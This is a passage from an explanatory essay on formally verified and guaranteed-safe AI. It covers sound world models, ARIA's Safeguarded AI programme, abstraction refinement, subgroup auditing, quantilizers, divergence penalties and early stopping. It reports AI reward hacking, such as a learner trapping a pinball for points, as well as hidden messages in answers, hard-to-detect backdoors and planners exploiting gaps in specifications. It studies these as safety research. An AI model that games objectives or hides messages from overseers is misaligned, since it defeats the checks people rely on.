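Suppose the specification forbids exposure above 50 in any of the hundred districts, but the world model tracks only the average. If the average is 10, a sound model must allow for as much as 1,000 units in one district, so the verifier rejects the plan. But if the specification only caps the average at 10, the verifier approves a plan that puts all 1,000 units in one district, however detailed the model is.

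A cautious author could declare a coarse value unacceptable whenever any of its sub-states is harmful. A limit must meet this condition to rule out a harm, but the author can meet it only for harms they know to look for, so the planner can still exploit one that nobody thought of.

Ammann's programme acknowledged this problem in its May 2026 call for proposals on cybersecurity. It warned that "the specification itself may be incomplete", and that the threat model, a description of the attacks a system must withstand, may omit real attacks. The programme therefore wants an independent red team to attack the verified software.

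The call deliberately limits its threat model to attacks that work by sending data to a running program. It excludes deceiving staff, tampering with suppliers, misconfigured systems and physical signals that leak information. The call estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, deceiving staff or compromising suppliers account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks. If verified software blocked these attacks, attackers would have a reason to switch to the others. Defenders might still benefit, since the remaining routes may cost attackers more and defenders could concentrate on them.

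Ammann has proposed another safeguard that would help with some unexpressed harms. It was meant to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The verifier would have to prove that a solution is the only correct one. The system could then return that solution or decline to answer, but it couldn't choose among several solutions that pass. If uniqueness is too strict, the verifier could limit how much information the choice contains.

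This also removes the selection that the relocation argument depends on, provided the problem has only one acceptable solution, but most planning problems have many. An author could make the solution unique by asking for the cheapest plan that meets the limits, but that would favour any plan that saves money through hidden harm.

### Whether useful sound models are possible

A sound model is easy to build if it is allowed to reject every plan. People disagree about whether they can build one that also approves enough good plans to be worth using.

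Ammann thinks coarse models can cover every hidden sub-state in many areas, because a proof often needs much less than a full prediction. For example, predicting how often a person infected with a virus will cough would require impossibly detailed measurements. But to guarantee that the virus won't infect people, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair would let the virus into a cell. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. Ammann accepts this drawback and doesn't present the method as feasible today.

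Critics also object that guarantees may hold only for a short time. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if a simple, reliable backup controller is available. An advanced controller runs the system only while the verifier can show that the backup could still bring it to safety. The verifier may need to check only two steps ahead. This suits an electricity grid that approaches a dangerous load gradually, but it wouldn't suit the lorry, which tips over without warning.

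Ammann also recommends monitoring the system as it runs and switching to a safer policy if observations differ from the model's predictions. In the depot, a monitor would detect the unexpected number of crashes, but only after some lorries had tipped over.

Ammann concedes that these methods work poorly where chaotic dynamics dominate or where the outcome depends on how individual people act. They work better when many individual actions average out. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 percent chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. About 10,000 kettles will be on, usually give or take a couple of hundred. But a planner that offers every household cheap electricity in the same minute could cause far more people to boil their kettles then. So a bound based on averaging is sound only if the planner can't coordinate people's actions or if the bound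 allows for that coordination.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model of people whose behaviour nobody can predict should allow a set of possible behaviours. The verifier must check the specification against every behaviour in the set. This keeps the model simple enough for people to understand, but the model can be useless if the set is large. For example, a sound model of the therapist chatbot's clients might have to allow that almost any reply could lead some client to do something dangerous, so the verifier would reject almost every reply. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety.

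Zac Hatfield-Dodds is much more sceptical. He attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal, but turned down an offer of co-authorship. He likes formal verification as an addition to current testing, but doesn't believe that people can build useful sound models or verify meaningful safety properties in such broad settings. He also complains that advocates discuss only well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the work is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general when arguing that it is important. As a test case, he asks what a world model and specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking valuable research.

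The complaint about scope is fair, because a verified controller for an electricity grid could be very valuable without making a general-purpose chatbot any safer. Hatfield-Dodds also supports monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee. This objection is less convincing, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and a monitor can reveal that it isn't.

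Another critic had a similar doubt, and thought that a realistic world model would have too many states and actions to check. Dalrymple agreed that the verifier would need a coarser description, and that tighter bounds take more computing time. But he argued that bounds can be sound even for a model with infinitely many states. If the bounds are too loose to show that a plan is safe, nobody releases the plan, so the project fails without causing a disaster. He also accepted that existing methods won't scale well. He expected AI to help find the proofs, and thought the hardest problem was creating a good framework for building world models out of parts.

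His logic is right, because a loose but sound bound can't approve a dangerous plan. But he assumes that people will respect the rejection. If the verifier rejects every lorry, the depot's manager has a strong incentive to bypass it or to replace the worst-case bounds with figures from past trips. Using those figures would bring back the averaging model, which approves one-sided loading.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's world model may take a form that people can't understand or audit. The planner might then predict exactly which sub-state its plan leads to, while the verifier has only a crude bound. If sound, that bound would still be safe, but it might be too loose for the verifier to approve many plans.

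Models that are both sound and useful therefore seem easiest to build where equipment or physical law limits what the planner can do to the hidden details. Building one for an open-ended conversation seems much harder.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme has funded some of the theory needed to build such models. ARIA says the programme's theory teams work on ways to "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". Some of the teams' projects have closed and others are still running.

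In the programme's current plan, Ammann wants a modelling language that can express both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't. The lorry model needs Knightian uncertainty because no fixed probability describes how a planner will load the lorries. The plan also covers systems that mix continuous physical processes with software and neural networks. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

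The programme originally also planned to develop AI systems that could use its tools, and to demonstrate them in physical settings such as energy networks. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained why Dalrymple, then the director, had stopped the competition for the AI work. Leading models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive without ARIA's help. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work into its tools.

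Ammann's programme then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications, but let the first round finish. One first-round project studied medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is working with companies to test possible uses. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser.

The cybersecurity call offered £20 million for three to six teams to build verified software and one red team to attack it. The teams would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for attacks, and one for reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The first projects were to start on September 1, 2026. After the first deadline, Ammann's programme kept the call open to builders, with quarterly reviews, and promised to announce the first successful teams within months.

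### Proofs about software

Recent demonstrations outside Ammann's programme show that AI can greatly reduce the labour of formal verification. According to the programme, proving the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, once took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models were asked to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. They succeeded in 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of Rust, and 27 percent in Lean.

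Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on this work, that success at a related task, automatic verification, had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. His team had also begun applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. Models have improved considerably since then, so AI can probably do better now.

Newer projects deal with software that people already use. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how Harmonic's AI agent, Aristotle, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company, SF-Tensor, is formalizing a low-level language for Nvidia's chips so that it can prove that programs for those chips are correct.

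These results weaken the objection that proofs will always take too much work. They are much weaker evidence on whether people can build sound models of the wider world, because a city or an ecosystem, unlike a programming language, isn't defined by rules that people wrote. Even in software, a proof covers only the properties in the specification. For example, a proof that a faster arithmetic library gives the same answers as the old one doesn't rule out that its running time depends on a secret key, which an attacker may be able to work out by measuring that time.

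A bet may provide a physical test. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes, among other projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 from a supporter of the approach that the project would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. If the locks exist by then, experts who have seen the design will have until the end of 2027 to pick one.

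While the two were settling the terms, another participant pointed out that they would need to define "picking". A robot arm that took the key from its owner's pocket presumably wouldn't count, but an unusual device that opened the lock without damaging it probably would. Someone else replied that finding a definition without loopholes was a large part of the challenge, and suggested that an arbiter judge whether the proof's definition was adequate.

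## Adding missing distinctions and limiting the search

A sound model protects people only from harms that the specification expresses. To protect them from other harms, the specification's author can add distinctions to it, or the planner's designers can limit the planner's search. Each method requires people to know something in advance and reduces performance somewhat.

### Finer limits

In the constant-returns example, suppose the author keeps the cap of 10 on the average and adds a cap of 20 on every district. The planner fills the favoured district to 20 and divides the remaining 980 units among the other districts, which all yield the same return per unit. Its plan is worth 980 + 1.1 × 20 = 1,002 instead of 1,100, a loss of about 9 percent, and no district comes near the illness threshold of 50.

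But a district's exposure is itself an average. If the favoured district has 100 equal blocks, an average of 20 allows a total of 2,000 units, and one block can receive all of them. The planner will send all the pollution to that block if polluting it raises the planner's objective even slightly more than polluting elsewhere in the district.

The district cap still helps, because without it a single block could receive 100,000 units, but it doesn't reduce the number of blocks where people could fall ill. The cap on the overall average allows exposures above 50 in at most 1,999 of the 10,000 blocks. A planner can reach that number with about 20 such blocks in each district, which keeps each district's average at only about 10.

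Capping every block at 50 would take 10,000 limits and as many measurements, and each block contains households that the planner might treat differently. Whoever writes the specification can stop adding finer limits at a scale where no available plan can treat people differently, such as a well-mixed room. They can also take finer details out of the planner's control, as mesh filters do in structural design. If every plant had to use chimneys that spread its pollution evenly over a district, the district cap would protect the blocks too.

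### Refinement after a false alarm

An author who divides everything ever more finely will add many distinctions that don't matter. Clarke and colleagues let a program choose them instead. Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, starts with a coarse model and adds a distinction only after a false alarm:

1. The program builds a coarse model that allows everything the detailed system can do.
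2. It checks the required property on the coarse model. If the property holds there, it also holds in the detailed system, and the program stops.
3. If the property fails, the check produces a counterexample, a coarse history that ends in a violation.
4. The program retraces this history in the detailed system, keeping track of every detailed state that fits so far. If some detailed history fits all the way to the end, the violation is real and the program reports it.
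5. If none fits, the counterexample is a false alarm. It arose because one coarse state combines detailed states that the system can reach with others from which the history could continue. The program splits that coarse state to separate them and returns to step 2.

The depot's plan is to balance every load. A model that tracks only total weight must allow a 20-tonne lorry to crash, because lopsided lorries tip over, so the check produces a counterexample. In the detailed system, the plan leads only to balanced lorries, which don't tip over. The program therefore splits "20 tonnes" into a balanced and a lopsided state, and the plan passes. A plan to load every lorry from one side still fails, now with a counterexample that can occur in the detailed system.

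If the system has finitely many states, the program always finishes, though in the worst case it restores nearly all the detail the coarse model left out. Finding the smallest sufficient split can be very slow, so Clarke and colleagues use a faster rule that may split more than necessary.

The method needs a detailed model for retracing histories and a property that already expresses the harm. It can make an overcautious check more permissive without making it unsafe, but it can't repair a specification that allows too much. If the only rule is an average of at most 10, the list with 9 units in each of 99 districts and 109 in the last passes at step 2, and refinement never begins. Someone has to examine plans that pass to discover a missing rule.

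### The Learner and the Auditor

Kearns and colleagues automated such an examination for classifiers as a game between two programs, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Learner picks a classifier with few errors. The Auditor picks the subgroup with the largest violation, and the Learner is penalized for it. In the simpler of two algorithms, each side responds in every round to the average of the other side's earlier choices. The result is a random choice among the classifiers the Learner has picked.

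The bank that accepted only blue men and green women could use such a lottery to choose between its classifier and the opposite one, which accepts only blue women and green men. If it uses each half the time, everyone has a 50 percent chance of a loan. The bank earns (210 + 200) ÷ 2 = 205 on average, about 2 percent less than before. The loss in performance can be larger on real data, as it was for the Communities and Crime classifiers.

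Both algorithms provably approach the best fair lottery if each side can always find its best response. For the Auditor, that means finding the worst-treated subgroup, which Kearns and colleagues prove is as hard as weak agnostic learning. An agnostic learner looks for the rule in some class that best predicts a label, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly. A weak agnostic learner only has to do noticeably better than guessing whenever some rule in the class does.

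The connection is easiest to see for a classifier that accepts half the population. Suppose a subgroup makes up a share s of the population and has an acceptance rate of ½ + d. Now predict that the classifier accepts everyone in the subgroup and rejects everyone else. This prediction is right for a share

½ + 2sd

of the population. If the subgroup is 10 percent of the population and has an acceptance rate of 70 percent, the prediction is right 54 percent of the time. For a subgroup with an unusually low rate, the opposite prediction works equally well. An auditor who finds a mistreated subgroup has therefore found a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin toss, and the reverse is also true.

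Learning such rules is intractable in the worst case, even when they are as simple as "green, female and over 60", so nobody should expect a fast auditing program that always succeeds. The difficulty is computation, not a lack of data. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define more than a million subgroups, but several thousand records are enough to estimate all their violations to within a few hundredths.

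The equivalence is also encouraging because it holds for each dataset separately, so ordinary methods such as logistic regression can audit well where they learn well. Worst-case hardness does not determine how often real audits fail.

### What an auditor can find

Finer limits protect people only along distinctions that an auditor can find. An auditor with no record of clients' favourite colours could not have discovered that the therapist chatbot treated people who liked red differently. Equal treatment for every conceivable group is also impossible because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Someone therefore has to choose a limited class of groups first.

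A planner also has to find a subgroup before it can exploit it, but the auditor may still be at a disadvantage because creating a pattern can be much easier than detecting one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a developer could give an AI model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A planner may also have information about people that the auditor lacks.

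AI systems could do some of the searching for gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose and criticize specifications, or to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. For example, if one specification caps the average and another caps every district, an AI system could return the list with 109 units in the last district, which only the first specification allows. People would then decide whether the list is acceptable.

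This requires people to recognize a harm when they see it, which is easier than listing every harm in advance. It also takes up their time, so the AI system has to choose carefully which cases to show them. But the comparison can't reveal a distinction that both candidate specifications lack. For example, if both measure only districts, comparing them won't reveal a difference between two arrangements of blocks within a district.

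### Goals that a plan can meet in full

The alternative is to accept that some distinctions will be missing and weaken the search that exploits them. Dalrymple and colleagues go some way towards this by ruling out unbounded specifications. A specification may require a health programme to add at least a million healthy years of life, but not as many as possible, because no plan could ever completely satisfy that demand. Its author has to decide how much is enough and give up any improvement beyond that level.

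As the cap on average exposure showed, this relieves the pressure on the specification but not on the details it leaves out.

If designers also gave the planner's own objective a threshold, accepting any plan worth at least 1,000, both the even list (worth 1,001) and the list with everything in the last district (worth 1,100) would qualify. Another problem is that a system that needs only a good enough result might get it by building a second system that maximizes. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes this possibility.

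### Choosing at random among good plans

Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016. It starts from a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those people would be likely to choose. It ranks them by measured merit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, with more common plans more likely to be picked. Few people would choose to build a maximizer, so a quantilizer would rarely do it.

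The safety guarantee follows from one observation. By discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution, a quantilizer makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before, and no plan gains more than that. If hidden harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of an ordinary plan) ÷ q

Suppose there are 100,000 equally common plans and 100 of them are disastrous, so a plan picked at random has a 0.001 chance of being disastrous. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks at random from the 1,000 plans with the highest measured merit. Even if all 100 disastrous plans are among them, the chance of picking one is 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. If disasters are unrelated to measured merit, the top 1,000 will contain about one disastrous plan, and the chance stays near 0.001. A maximizer always picks the top plan, so if that plan is disastrous, the chance of disaster is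 1.

The price is a lower score. If measured merit follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the trade looks like this:

| Fraction kept (q) | Average measured merit | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary plan) | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 100% |

A planner that draws n ordinary plans and keeps the best has a similar guarantee, because the chance that the n plans include a disastrous one is at most n times the chance that a single draw is disastrous. With 100 draws, the bound is again 0.1, but the average measured merit is only 2.51. Taylor showed that no method with the same limit on added harm scores better than a quantilizer. The limit on the chance of disaster also holds whether errors have light or heavy tails.

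People do need to know how often ordinary plans are disastrous. If q = 0.01, fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary plans can be disastrous if the quantilizer's risk is to stay below one in a thousand. To establish that with 95 percent confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 ordinary plans for harms that the specification doesn't measure and find no disasters.

### Limits of quantilizers

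Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined a further condition. Carey splits a plan's true merit into a measured part and a hidden part. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and its average among ordinary plans is no worse than −k, then the quantilizer loses at most k/q to hidden harm. If plans can also have hidden benefits of up to c, the possible loss grows by

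c × (1 − q) ÷ q

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose 99 percent of ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1 and the rest have a hidden harm of 99. The average is zero, so ordinary plans look harmless. But if the harmful 1 percent have the highest measured scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always chooses one of them and causes a hidden harm of 99. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't, either copying ordinary behaviour or maximizing the measured score has a better guarantee than the quantilizer. If neither has a limit, only copying ordinary behaviour has a guarantee.

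Carey also tested the method in three simulated tasks. A reinforcement learner that maximized the measured score did badly in all of them. In pinball, for example, it trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it there to collect points. The quantilizers did better than this learner in every task. Compared with a program that imitated human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 was clearly better at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in pinball and in a driving task.

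Pinball was the only task in which hidden merit had an upper limit, so it should have suited quantilizers best. A shortage of examples may explain the poor result, since 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four.

A more basic problem is that some goals need unusual plans. If only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose a cure at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q to one in a million makes success likely, but the safety bound is then useless unless disasters are much rarer than that among ordinary plans.

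MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly when they make the same kind of decision repeatedly. At a baseline risk of 0.001 per decision, a hundred ordinary decisions have about a 10 percent chance of at least one disaster. If a quantilizer raises the risk to 0.1 per decision, at least one disaster in the hundred is almost certain. Designers can apply q once to a whole series of decisions, but then the quantilizer can improve each decision much less.

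### Penalizing departures from ordinary behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also starts from ordinary behaviour, which it calls the base policy. It defines a proxy as an objective that has a positive correlation r with true merit in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to less true merit than the base policy achieves. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. Higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when the cars drive normally, but this correlation breaks down when an AI system optimizes speed alone.

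They subtract a penalty from the proxy for departing from the base policy, and prove that the result gives a lower bound on the improvement in true merit. A stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty. The idea takes three steps:

1. Measure the proxy and true merit in standard deviations above their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r × true merit + √(1 − r²) × W, where W is an error with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with true merit.
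2. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average of (new probability ÷ old probability − 1)² under the base policy. The average of W under the new policy can't be larger than √D.
3. Therefore, the gain in true merit is at least (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r.

A quantilizer shows how this works, because its divergence is simply 1/q − 1. With r = 0.9 and normally distributed scores, the formula gives:

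| Fraction kept (q) | Divergence D | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | At least 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.40 | At least 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.75 | At least 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.67 | No worse than −1.86 |

The correlation guarantees that a moderate search improves true merit. True merit may still rise under the harder search in the last row, but the correlation no longer guarantees it.

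Companies that train chatbots usually penalize a different measure, the KL divergence, which rises less when a rare plan becomes much more likely. For example, raising the probability of one plan from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence but about 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The difference matters if the hidden harm of rare plans can be enormous.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations that policies lead to, not just their actions. A driver who turns the wheel differently once, at a cliff edge, takes almost the same actions overall but can end up in a very different situation. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in training a language model, penalizing differences in situations gave better results on the true objective than the usual penalty on differences in actions.

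The method needs a base policy and an estimate of r, and rare harm can make that estimate badly wrong. Suppose a proxy matches true merit exactly, except that one ordinary plan in 10,000 does hidden harm equal to 100 standard deviations. The true correlation is then only about 0.71. But a sample of 1,000 plans has a 90 percent chance of containing no harmful plans, and the correlation will then appear perfect.

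### Stopping early

People can also let the planner optimize freely and stop it before true merit falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using small simulated worlds such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 percent of their experiments, true reward eventually fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

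Their explanation is geometric. A policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so the weights define the direction in which reward increases fastest. The proxy's direction differs from the true reward's by some angle. Optimization first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to move along that edge, which may take it away from the true reward's direction.

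If people know that the angle between the two directions is at most θ, they can set a safe stopping rule. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true one, so it can't reduce true reward as long as φ + θ is no more than 90 degrees. If θ is 30 degrees, optimization should stop once its steps point more than 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction.

The same rule would stop relocation in the district example almost at once. Starting from zero pollution, the planner raises all exposures together until it reaches the cap, with about 9.99 units in each ordinary district and 10.99 in the last. After that, it can only move pollution between districts, and each move gains very little for its size. These moves point about 89.4 degrees away from the planner's objective, so the rule forbids them unless θ is below 0.6 degrees. The planner ends with a value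 of about 1,001 instead of 1,100. This keeps everyone below the illness threshold, although the rule's guarantee covers only harm that is a weighted sum of the exposures.

Early stopping prevented the fall in true reward in all the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward. It also requires a trustworthy upper limit on the angle θ. That is a weaker requirement than knowing the exact breaking point, which Maier and colleagues argue nobody can locate in advance. But someone writing a specification who doesn't know which harms are missing has little basis for setting a limit, and if the limit is 90 degrees, the rule allows only steps straight along the proxy's direction.

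Neth discusses a version that requires less knowledge. People choose the best proxy they can, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop if things get worse. Then they look for a better proxy and start again. This may not improve on the starting point, because things may get worse immediately. It also fails if the damage appears late or if people can't tell whether the planner caused it. The approach assumes that the AI system will let people switch it off.

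Stopping early therefore works best for gradual, reversible changes. People could halt a slow shift of pollution towards one district after the first complaints, but they would have no time to halt a software change that blacks out a city within seconds.

### Freezing attributes and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a robot that drives every attribute its proxy doesn't mention to its minimum, and they propose two remedies. The first is to have the robot keep the unmentioned attributes constant. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the remaining attributes as people do.

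In the recommender system example, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If it holds diversity and well-being constant, it can raise the other two to about 3.74 each. Utility then rises to about 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. Without the restriction, utility would end at 14.1.

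The loss depends on the starting point. If the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the squares already add up to 100, so it can't improve anything without lowering diversity or well-being, and utility stays at 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. With a safety specification, the planner would have to preserve details that the verifier can't detect.

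Their second remedy is to update the proxy. People check the state of the world at regular intervals, then send the robot a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case, the robot could destroy something valuable between two checks for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an unmentioned attribute only as far as it must to raise the proxy.

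People should then put into the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommender system, these are the attributes with the lowest values. If revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, people would choose revenue and engagement quality. Utility rises from 16 to 20 as all four attributes approach 5, but falls to 14.1 if nobody changes the proxy at that point. The guarantee therefore holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people check.

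Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check, people choose only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot holds the others constant. Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 3, 9 and 3:

| Round | Attributes in the proxy | Resulting values | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1, 3, 9, 3 | 16 |
| 1 | First and third | 6.4, 3, 6.4, 3 | 18.8 |
| 2 | First and second | 5, 5, 6.4, 3 | 19.4 |
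| 3 | Third and fourth | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

All four attributes enter the proxy at some point. Neth objects that people must therefore be able to measure all of them, although proxies exist because some attributes are difficult or impossible to measure. People must also know the sensitivities, which depend on true utility, and the robot must keep some attributes constant even though nobody may be able to observe them. Neth doubts that people would need a proxy if all this were possible. Neth also considers the result's compactness assumption too strong.

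The objection about measurement is the most serious one for safety specifications, because hidden harm is harm that the specification's variables don't measure. The objection is weaker when measurement is expensive but possible. A city that can't examine every resident's lungs each day might examine them once a year and then adjust its pollution limits.

To decide whether such measurement is worthwhile, Neth compares the utility lost by measuring with the utility lost by maximizing the proxy. In the example with happiness and beauty, the best feasible state has a utility of 6.64 and maximizing the proxy leads to 4.25, so finding and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.39 in utility.
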